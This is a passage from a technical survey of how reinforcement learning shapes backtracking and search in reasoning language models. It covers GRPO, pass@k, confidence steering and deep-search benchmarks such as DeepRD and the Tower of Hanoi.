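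### A reward for the answer alone

In each training step, the model wrote 16 chains of thought for each of 32 questions. A program compared the final answers with known solutions, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. It gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between prescribed tags. GRPO, the method that Qin and colleagues used on Countdown, then compares the reward $r_i$ of each chain with the rewards of the others for the same question:

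$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

The update makes the tokens of a chain more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier version.

Suppose all 16 chains follow the format and four are correct. Each correct chain has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one chain is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success is reinforced strongly. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

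The advantage applies to the whole chain, so when a chain contains a bad approach, a sentence abandoning it, and a second approach that reaches the right answer, the update makes all three more likely. Backtracking can therefore become more common without anyone defining or labelling it, but so can a pointless "wait" in a chain that would have succeeded anyway.

### How the traces changed

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer per problem. Later models have surpassed these scores from January 2025. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy rose most at the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%.

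The chains grew longer throughout training. DeepSeek's researchers counted reflective words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers treat the spike as a sign that the model had learned a new form of reflection. But at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum chain length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped then. The higher limit may explain some of the late change.

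In a trace that the paper prints as an "aha moment", the model has to solve $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. It squares both sides twice, reaches an equation with $x^4$ in it, and interrupts itself with "Wait, wait". It then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again, so in the lines shown it backtracks but follows the same branch.

Counting words like "wait" can't distinguish checking a result from changing direction. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a report on training a reasoning model, classifies a step in a trace as backtracking only if it abandons a failed line of reasoning and turns to an alternative. It classifies checking a result as verification. Under this stricter rule, much of what other studies call backtracking would be verification.

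### What the base model had already seen

DeepSeek's researchers say that reflection emerged by itself during reinforcement learning, but their appendix makes this less certain. V3-Base had trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, and on web pages that contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The researchers acknowledge that it had therefore seen many reasoning traces and could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

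A control experiment used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, while the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. So the gains don't depend on a base model trained on the output of reasoning models. The experiment is weaker evidence about backtracking, because the base model could have learned to correct itself from human writing, and the higher scores don't show that it had begun to do so.

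The size of the starting model also mattered. In DeepSeek's early attempts, general-purpose models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not improve their scores on the AIME. Their answers got longer but more repetitive. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains.

### Four behaviours and two base models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) compared two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, the task used in Gandhi's earlier Stream of Search study. Both models started with similarly low scores and were trained with the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from about step 30, and it finished at about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%.

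To explain the gap, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers. One of their puzzles asks for 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and has the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The behaviours might look like this:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Verification | "30 − 25 + 3 is 8, and 8 × 4 is 32, so this works." |
| Backtracking | "30 × 3 is already 90, so I'll drop that and try subtracting." |
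| Subgoal setting | "First I'll make a small number out of 30 and 25." |
| Backward chaining | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers have to make 8." |

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed them more often than the small Llama but still backtracked little. As Qwen improved during training, it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama still rarely did either.

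That is only a correlation, so Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to display chosen behaviours, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. It stayed at 30% to 35% when the chains of thought were empty or replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length, so extra tokens alone did not help.

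The researchers also made a version of the examples that kept the behaviours but had only wrong solutions. Llama did just as well after training on these. It apparently learned a way of searching from the examples, then learned from the rewards which searches succeed. This fits how GRPO works, since a behaviour has to occur in some successful chains before the update can make it more common.

What the model learned still depended on the task. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. Countdown suits trial and error, so training on proofs or programming may favour different behaviours. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another, so a trace can contain fewer reflective words and still be a search.

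In a last experiment, Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from each of two mathematical text collections for the behaviours and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. They selected documents that did contain them, had a larger Qwen model rewrite these as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then matched Qwen on Countdown. A control set without the behaviours, rewritten by the same Qwen model, brought little improvement. This is good evidence that ordinary text can supply the behaviours reinforcement learning needs, although all the tests used small models on one puzzle.

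### Too little and too much

Training examples with backtracking don't help on every task. Cai and colleagues found that harder tasks benefit from more wrong turns in the training traces. On their easiest task, which uses rows of coloured cells, all three models did best with no wrong turns, scoring 90.1% to 94.1%, compared with 82.6% to 91.4% with three per trace. A later test with Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model, confirmed that one wrong turn works best on Countdown. The model scored 47.6% with one, 35.2% with none and 29.3% with three.

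Their Sudoku runs show that reinforcement learning can fail when the starting model can't already solve any of the problems. Qwen2.5-3B couldn't solve any of the test puzzles before training. A correct answer earned 0.9 points and the right format 0.1. Under reinforcement learning alone, the model's reward stayed at 0.1, so it had learned only the format. It began to solve puzzles only when the researchers fine-tuned it on traces from a search program before reinforcement learning.

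Cai and colleagues also confirmed that wrong answers in the examples do little harm. In most tasks, models that started from their own failed attempts improved similarly to those that started from successful ones. But when they paired each question with the reasoning and answer from another, reinforcement learning almost stopped working. Valmeekam and colleagues had found that swapping traces did not harm small maze models, but they had kept the correct plan with each maze, whereas Cai and colleagues mismatched the answers too.

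### The dispute over pass@k

Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that if reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the base model already does, the base model might solve the same problems with enough attempts. Cai and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that base models can equal or beat their reinforcement-trained versions on measures such as pass@k.

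Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. On the first attempt, the trained model scores 70% and the base model 2%. But the trained model's pass@k stays at 70% however many samples it draws, while the base model's reaches 70% at about 60 samples and 99% at 256.

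In terms of search, such a result would mean that training concentrated probability on successful paths the base model already found occasionally, and opened no new ones. Samples would also become less varied, and the trained model could lose some paths that the base model sometimes took. Qin and colleagues' direct Countdown model also gave better first answers but less variety.

One objection is that pass@k can count correct answers reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model that had narrowed the range with a little algebra would do better. Some of the base model's successes at large k on such problems may therefore come from chains that don't contain a valid solution.

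The measure also assumes a perfect checker, and repeated sampling gained little on Countdown without one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME with one answer and only 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers. It is not R1's base model, so this doesn't refute Yue and colleagues.

The objection most relevant to search is that strengthening existing moves can greatly raise the success rate when a problem requires many of them. If the base model picks a good branch only half the time in the earlier problem with 20 branch points, it gets through all 20 about once in a million attempts. Training that raises each choice to 95% adds no new move, yet the model now succeeds 36% of the time. If a base model catches up with the trained one within 256 samples, the test problems contain the equivalent of only about eight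 such 50% choices, so the results are weak evidence about problems with many more.

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a toy graph. $W$ branches lead from a fork to different end nodes, one of which is the target. Each branch contains $K$ places where $L$ parallel edges join the same two nodes. The model chooses its next edge based only on the current one and doesn't know which branch is right, so it will often reach a wrong end node and have to go back to the fork.

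At each of the $K$ places on the way back, one edge continues towards the fork and $L$ edges lead back towards the dead end. The pretrained model chooses among them at random. Fine-tuning on shortest paths doesn't change this, because a shortest path never includes a return. The model has to make $K$ unlikely choices in a row to escape, and its expected time to reach the target grows in proportion to $WL^K$. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for length, teaches it to keep going back until it reaches the fork. The time then grows in proportion to $WK$. With $W=10$ branches, $K=5$ and $L=4$, and leaving out constant factors, the expected time is 50 with reinforcement learning and 10,240 without it.

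In this graph, training only sharpens existing behaviour, because the pretrained model already gave every backward move some probability. Even so, the search becomes exponentially faster. The proof therefore shows that sharpening can have an effect this large, but it doesn't establish that this happened in R1. The model in the proof is far simpler than a transformer, and a verifier stops it when it reaches the target, so it never has to recognise a solution.

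Wei and Kim also prove that a model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating examples from the reinforcement-trained model, including its dead ends. DeepSeek had seen a comparable effect in practice. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 72.6%. A model can thus learn from another model's traces what it would rarely have found in its own attempts. Any limit Yue and colleagues found applies to reinforcement learning from a given starting point, not to training in general.

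### Second thoughts after the answer

A model that writes "wait" before a correct answer may not have needed to. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines about 9,400 traces from three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It marks every sentence in which the model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped.

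| Model | Traces with only one distinct answer | Average times they state it |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 |

In most traces, then, the model kept rechecking an answer that it never changed. This shows that repeated checks of a finished answer seldom change it, but not that most backtracking is useless, because the count leaves out approaches the model may have tried and rejected before its first answer.

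Cheng and colleagues then looked for what makes a model stop. After each answer, they had the model complete a sentence rating its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the model's internal vectors separately for high and low ratings, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space that they could add to or subtract from its vectors as it wrote.

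Subtracting the confidence direction after an answer raised the probability that the next word was "wait", "but" or something similar by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. A direction derived from the places where models stopped or carried on affected these words about as strongly but barely moved the confidence ratings. So the confidence direction captures something that influences both the ratings and the choice of words, not just a preference for certain words. It doesn't fully explain when models stop, since the ratings were only weakly correlated with stopping.

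The researchers also applied the direction continuously, starting from an answer midway through a trace. Increasing confidence shortened the remaining text by about 1,300 tokens and led to about four fewer stated answers, while decreasing it added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five answers. Accuracy changed little in either case, so on these questions most of the later checking could be removed without much loss, and additional checking had no clear benefit.

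*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) derives a direction for backtracking in the same way and argues that training makes new use of representations the base model already has. Its simpler measure of backtracking is the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". This is adequate for detecting a change in style, but a model steered to write "wait" more often isn't necessarily exploring more branches.

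In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure of a solution inside the model. They represented this structure as a DAG, a graph whose edges have a direction and never form a loop, which can show which facts each step of a proof depends on. They trained simple probes to recover these dependencies from the internal vectors of Qwen3 models. In Qwen3-14B, the structure became clearer as the model wrote traces that ended correctly, but hardly changed in those that ended wrongly. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained for long reasoning, the structure became clearer before accuracy rose. Pushing the vectors of a 4-billion-parameter model towards the correct graph turned some wrong answers into right ones.

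These results suggest that long reasoning does more than postpone an answer the model already has. But the graph contains only the steps of the finished proof, with no dead ends, so the probes can't show whether the model found the proof by backtracking.

### The cost of failed branches

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of a trace goes into branches that the model later abandons. They collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, using 300 competition problems and 198 science questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to convert each trace into a graph and mark the abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked as abandoned, so a 16-step trace with four abandoned steps scores 25%.

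Hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so the researchers compared each trace only with others for the same question. In most models, shorter traces and traces with less checking were still more often correct, though Claude 3.7 did better in mathematics when it checked more. The failed-step fraction was the most consistent predictor. A lower fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models and on both sets of questions.

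The fraction also helped choose among parallel samples. Feng and colleagues drew 64 answers to each problem of the 2025 AIME and picked the one with the lowest fraction, which improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. They present this as causal evidence, but selection would work just as well if a high fraction were only a symptom of confusion and did not itself cause errors.

A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. The researchers took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the failed branch either deleted or replaced by a short summary.

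| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy in all four cases, which suggests that abandoned text still influences a model after it backtracks. Replacing the branch with a summary preserved most of the benefit in three of them, which supports methods such as PENCIL.

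The size of the effect is less certain. All the traces had ended in wrong answers, so deleting almost any part might have helped by giving the model a fresh start. Deleting an equally long successful branch would have measured this, but none of the three versions does so.

### Leaving a good branch too soon

A high failed-step fraction could also come from what researchers call underthinking, where a model switches to another idea before working out a promising one. The remedy would be less backtracking, so that the model stays on its current branch. In the number puzzle, for example, an underthinking model would choose 2 + 3, then go back to try 2 × 5 without completing 5 + 5 = 10.

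The failed-step fraction doesn't show whether a model abandoned a branch too early or was right to abandon it. Feng and colleagues stress that their label marks only that a branch was abandoned, not whether its steps were correct. Deleting the abandoned branch doesn't settle the matter either, because the model may take up the same branch again when it continues, and this time finish it. A direct test would be to make the model continue from the point where it abandoned the branch and count how often it then succeeds.

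Indirect evidence suggests that the timing of backtracking matters. Ling and colleagues improved small reasoning models by choosing the first word of each step for them, which changed when they reconsidered and carried on. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both kinds of mistake in R1, whose long chains sometimes weren't thorough enough and sometimes got trapped in a wrong line of reasoning. At least one of 64 chains was correct on 90.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, about ten points more than R1 scored with a single chain. On that tenth of the problems, R1 could find a path to the answer but did not reliably take it or return to it in one attempt.

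## Reasoning models on deeper searches: enumeration, long paths and the Tower of Hanoi

A model that sometimes overlooks a good branch has more chances to go wrong on deeper problems. In 2025, three groups of researchers made problems deeper until reasoning models failed. The models had to list every permutation of some numbers, find paths of hundreds of steps through a graph, or write out the moves of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy collapsed in all three tests, but only partly because of poor search.

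### What counts as a systematic search

Lu and colleagues call a search systematic if its trace meets three requirements:

- **Validity.** Every step follows the rules of the problem.
- **Effectiveness.** The trace reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity.** Every state in the trace is needed. Without it, the trace would be invalid or would contain fewer goals or dead ends.

Dead ends count as necessary because they rule out alternatives. The depth-first search in the puzzle of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5 was therefore systematic, even though it rejected 13, 7 and 30 before finding 5 + 5. Checking 13 a second time would violate necessity, using the 3 twice would violate validity, and giving up at 30 would violate effectiveness.

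Lu and colleagues looked for violations in six reasoning models on eight tasks, including counting letters, factoring numbers and the Game of 24. The prompts prescribed a format for each step, so that a program could compare the model's trace with a correct one. They found eight types of error, in three groups:

| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the bounds of the problem, skipping part of the search, returning to the wrong state |
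| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting explored states, repeating the same steps endlessly |
| Evaluation errors | Using an outdated state, miscalculating or misreading, drawing a conclusion that contradicts the trace |

One small model had to find the largest number in every run of five in a list of 30. It miscounted the list as 29 numbers, so it checked 25 runs instead of 26. In a Game of 24 with the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8, another model alternated between two attempts about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. It never found 8 × (2 + 13 − 12), which equals 24. Unlike these search failures, evaluation errors can also occur in a chain with nothing to search.

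### Listing every permutation

To measure how much of a search space models cover, Lu and colleagues had them write out every distinct permutation of a list that may contain repeated numbers. The list 1, 3, 1, for example, has three. A solver can do this by depth-first search, building each permutation one number at a time, then going back a step to try the next number. The score is the share of permutations found.

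The six models were DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. All of them found a smaller share as the number of permutations grew, and the share fell sooner for the smaller models. The curves for R1, Claude and o3 each come from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

Every complete permutation is a goal, so the task tests whether a model visits all the branches, not whether it can tell good branches from bad. It also requires long answers, since seven different numbers have 5,040 permutations. The three smaller models could write at most 32,768 tokens, or about six per permutation. A low score on a large list can therefore mean that a model lost track of which permutations it had listed, reached its token limit or stopped early.

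### Why skipped branches can go unnoticed

The formula by Lu and colleagues for a solver that sometimes overlooks a branch shows how such a solver can look faultless on shallow problems. If it keeps the needed branch at each decision with probability $q$, and the tree has depth $d$ and $m$ solutions, its chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-q^{d-1})^m$. With $q$ at 98% and five solutions, the results are:

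| Depth | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% |
| 50 | about 90% |
| 200 | about 9% |

The solver is equally careful at every depth. A benchmark of problems with depth 10 would give no hint of what happens at 200.

The formula treats the five solutions as independent, which they can't be in a binary tree, because at least three of them must lie below the same first branch. A solver that skips that branch misses all three. If the solver drops each branch independently, shared branches make its chance of success lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where the five solutions share almost their whole path, the chance at depth 50 is close to that for a single solution, about 37%.

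Lu and colleagues also assume that the solver has time for more than $d\cdot 2^d$ steps, which is about 56 million billion at depth 50. No model could write out a search that long, so the formula covers only the effect of skipped branches and leaves out failures from running out of room.

### Paths with a lookahead of up to 800

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, by Revanth Rameshkumar and colleagues, asks for a single path, which avoids the long lists of the permutation task. On the hard problems of NLGraph, an earlier collection of graph puzzles, R1 found a correct path 96% of the time and o3-mini 99%. But these problems have an expected lookahead below 2, so a solver rarely has to explore more than a step or two before it can pick the right branch.

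The researchers therefore built the Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, which contains 2,220 problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800. The start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches, and exactly one path leads to the goal. Each graph comes in two versions. In the first, the model receives a shuffled list of numbered edges and must write the whole path. In the second, the edges become English rules about invented properties, as in PrOntoQA, and the model only has to give the next step of the proof.

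They tested R1, o3-mini and two models not trained for long reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. On the graph version, accuracy was high at small lookaheads and dropped abruptly to zero as the lookahead grew. The drop came later for the reasoning models, at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200. All the models failed at smaller lookaheads when the start node had more branches. On the proof version, the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of only about 16 to 32.

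The researchers could afford to run the full o3 on only a few settings, with ten problems each. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it found one of the ten paths at each lookahead when there were two branches, and none when there were more. On the proof version at the same lookaheads, o3 did about as well as guessing, which gives the right next step half the time with two branches and 6% of the time with 16.

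### One missed edge

R1's chain of thought is public, so the researchers could look for the mistakes behind its failures at lookaheads of 300 and above. They read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, it missed a necessary edge partway along the path, and in the other five it overlooked one of the branches at the start. It then usually searched the remaining branches correctly and found no route to the goal. R1 skipped part of the search in the way Lu and colleagues describe.

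They also read 20 traces that ended in a wrong path. The most common mistake was an invented edge, which occurred in 16 traces, followed by a missed edge, which occurred in 13. In 11 traces, R1 missed one edge and invented another, in either order, and so reached the goal through the wrong branch.

When only one path leads to the goal, a model can fail by missing a single edge. If it finds each edge of a 300-step path 99% of the time and never corrects an omission, it completes the path in 5% of attempts. At 99.9% per edge, it succeeds in 74%.

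### The same collapse without branches

To check how much of the failure was due to search, Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested chains, graphs in which every node has at most one outgoing edge. A solver only has to find the next edge repeatedly, for up to 1,536 steps. All the models did much better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell quickly on long chains. When the researchers listed the edges in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect.

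Listing the edges in order removes the need to find each one in a long shuffled list, without changing the length of the answer or the number of steps. Looking up edges must therefore have caused most of the errors on chains. Frydenlund and Saparov's group had found the same difficulty in small transformers.

Models do better on chains, but branching graphs both require search and have longer edge lists, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search alone. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 300 has at least about 600 edges, so a chain of 600 steps would be a fairer comparison. Listing a branching graph's edges in a helpful order would separate the two effects more clearly. Without such a test, DeepRD shows that models fail on deep search problems but not how much of the failure comes from choosing among branches.

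R1 and o3 date from 2025. The later GPT-5.2 answered connectivity questions almost perfectly when it reasoned in writing, but the graphs in those questions were smaller than the hardest ones in DeepRD, so the two results don't conflict.

### How deep are real problems?

Rameshkumar and colleagues compared these limits with existing graphs and proofs. They calculated the lookahead needed to get between random pairs of nodes in large real graphs. In both a large knowledge graph and a pool of 24 other graph datasets, the 99th percentile was a lookahead of 100. The reasoning models they tested should therefore be able to solve most such problems.

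Proofs looked harder, since the median proof in NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs, was 16 lines long, and a quarter were longer than 32 lines, about where accuracy on the proof version of DeepRD had collapsed. But the number of lines is only a rough measure of the lookahead a proof requires, because a line can contain several deductions or none. The wording of a line also often suggests the next step, while DeepRD's invented rules give no such clues. Similarly, random pairs of nodes in a knowledge graph don't represent the questions people ask of it.

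In a more direct test, the researchers changed one detail in a real proof, such as the direction of an inequality, and asked the models to find the faulty line. Accuracy dropped sharply as proofs grew longer. The models also reported errors in some unaltered proofs, partly because the collection is noisy, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The task requires checking each line but not searching for a proof.

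### Four puzzles from Apple

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the most widely discussed of the three tests in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other puzzles were Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

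A simple rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. To move $n$ discs, a solver moves the upper $n-1$ to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. The number of moves is therefore $M(n)=2M(n-1)+1=2^n-1$. A solver that knows this rule never has to choose between branches, so it avoids the search among $3^n$ arrangements that it would otherwise need.

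The researchers mainly tested R1, V3, o3-mini, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, taking 25 samples per puzzle size. The versions without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles and wrote less. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but every model failed on large ones.

| Puzzle | Size at which the reasoning models began to collapse | Moves in the shortest solution |
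|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 discs | 127 to 255 |
| Checkers Jumping | 4 pieces a side | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse, the chains became shorter, even though most were well below the 64,000-token limit. In its traces for easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and went on to consider wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right solution late, after several wrong attempts, and past the point of collapse it did not find it at all.

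When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The researchers concluded that the models could not reliably follow an explicit procedure, let alone develop general ways of solving problems. But following a given procedure requires no search, and since providing it didn't help, the failures on these two puzzles probably came from carrying out the moves.

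### The objection about token limits

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argued that the models had failed at typing out long answers, not at reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 discs takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple's set-up allowed. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

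The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the move list takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen first put the limit much lower, wrongly assuming that models write out every partial list as they reason. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much room they had.

Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper, which dropped puzzles with more than 12 discs. They noted that the first mistake came around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. If the model had merely cut its answer short, the moves it did give would have been correct. They also ran R1 with greedy decoding to see whether random sampling of tokens had caused the errors. R1 then collapsed at eight discs, one disc sooner than with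 sampling, which had scored 18.2% at that size.

DeepRD provides further evidence on token limits, because the path a model has to write grows only in proportion to the depth. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and they wrote less on difficult problems, as the models in Apple's study had. When the edges were listed in order, they could also write out long paths almost without error. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore reject token limits as the cause of the collapse in their own test, though V3 and GPT-4o sometimes ran out of tokens.

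The short program is good evidence that the models had learned the rule. It is weaker evidence of search or execution, since the recursive solution is a standard textbook example and the computer running it makes all the moves. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs for this reason. The two sides disagree partly about what the test should measure, and someone who wants the puzzle solved has no reason to forbid the program.

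### Why the drop looks so sudden

The share of Tower of Hanoi puzzles a model solves can drop suddenly as discs are added, even if its accuracy per move stays the same, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right and never repairs an error completes 77% of puzzles with eight discs, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

This weakens an argument in a later study. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold of difficulty. They take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they propose that a model with real algorithmic reasoning would decline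 gradually. But a solver that follows the correct algorithm with a small constant error rate also declines abruptly on the Tower of Hanoi. They also define the threshold as the point of steepest decline, which every falling curve has.

But a constant error rate doesn't quite fit Apple's results. If Claude's first mistake with eight discs typically came near move 40, its error rate was around 2.5% per move. At that rate it would have solved fewer than half of the five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of them. So the error rate must have been higher on larger puzzles.

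Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. When attention picks out the tokens it needs, it also gives a little weight to similar ones, and these small errors add up over the length of the task. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold. The number of directions in which the error can push the output is a parameter, and with two of them the predicted accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

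$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. Other values need a longer formula with the same general shape. The table compares it with a constant error rate, with both set to give 79% at eight discs.

| Discs | Moves | Constant error rate | Accumulating error, $r=10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 89% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 79% | 79% |
| 9 | 511 | 62% | 32% |
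| 10 | 1,023 | 38% | 9% |

The accumulating error leaves accuracy almost perfect up to a certain length and then lowers it quickly, as in Apple's test. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 on about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks. The formula fitted most of the tasks well but failed completely on one. The good fit shows that the collapse can occur without any change in how the model reasons, but it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause.

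### A million moves, one at a time

If errors build up over a long text, giving the model a fresh start for every move should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning. Each call contained the strategy, the current arrangement of the discs and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement, which a program passed to the next call.

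For every move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, all the wrong answers agree, and the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the chance of completing $s$ moves is

$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

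With an error rate of one in a thousand, close to what the researchers measured, taking a single answer per move would have practically no chance of success. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

The error rate for single moves hardly changed as the number of discs grew, which supports the view that long chains cause much of the failure. Of the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues measured, o3-mini had the lowest error rate per move, yet it had collapsed in Apple's test when it had to write the whole solution. The result concerns only execution, because the prompt supplied the strategy and the program kept track of the discs, so the model had nothing to search for.

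Shorter answers alone do not prevent failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, without voting, and it still failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle with only four discs. Their moves were legal, but they often shifted discs back and forth endlessly, which is one of the failures that Lu and colleagues describe.

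Voting also needs the correct move to be the most common answer at every step. Pushkin and Abbé found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi, where o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 discs. It does not hold for Checkers Jumping, where both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got certain moves wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the positions alone don't explain the difficulty. Playing several moves ahead helped GPT-5.2, as it had helped o4-mini. In tests published in March 2026, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 15 pieces a side this way and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves.

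### River Crossing

More than the other puzzles in this dispute, River Crossing depends on finding a solution rather than writing out a long one. Several actors, each with an agent, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Apple's test, the models typically failed within a few moves.

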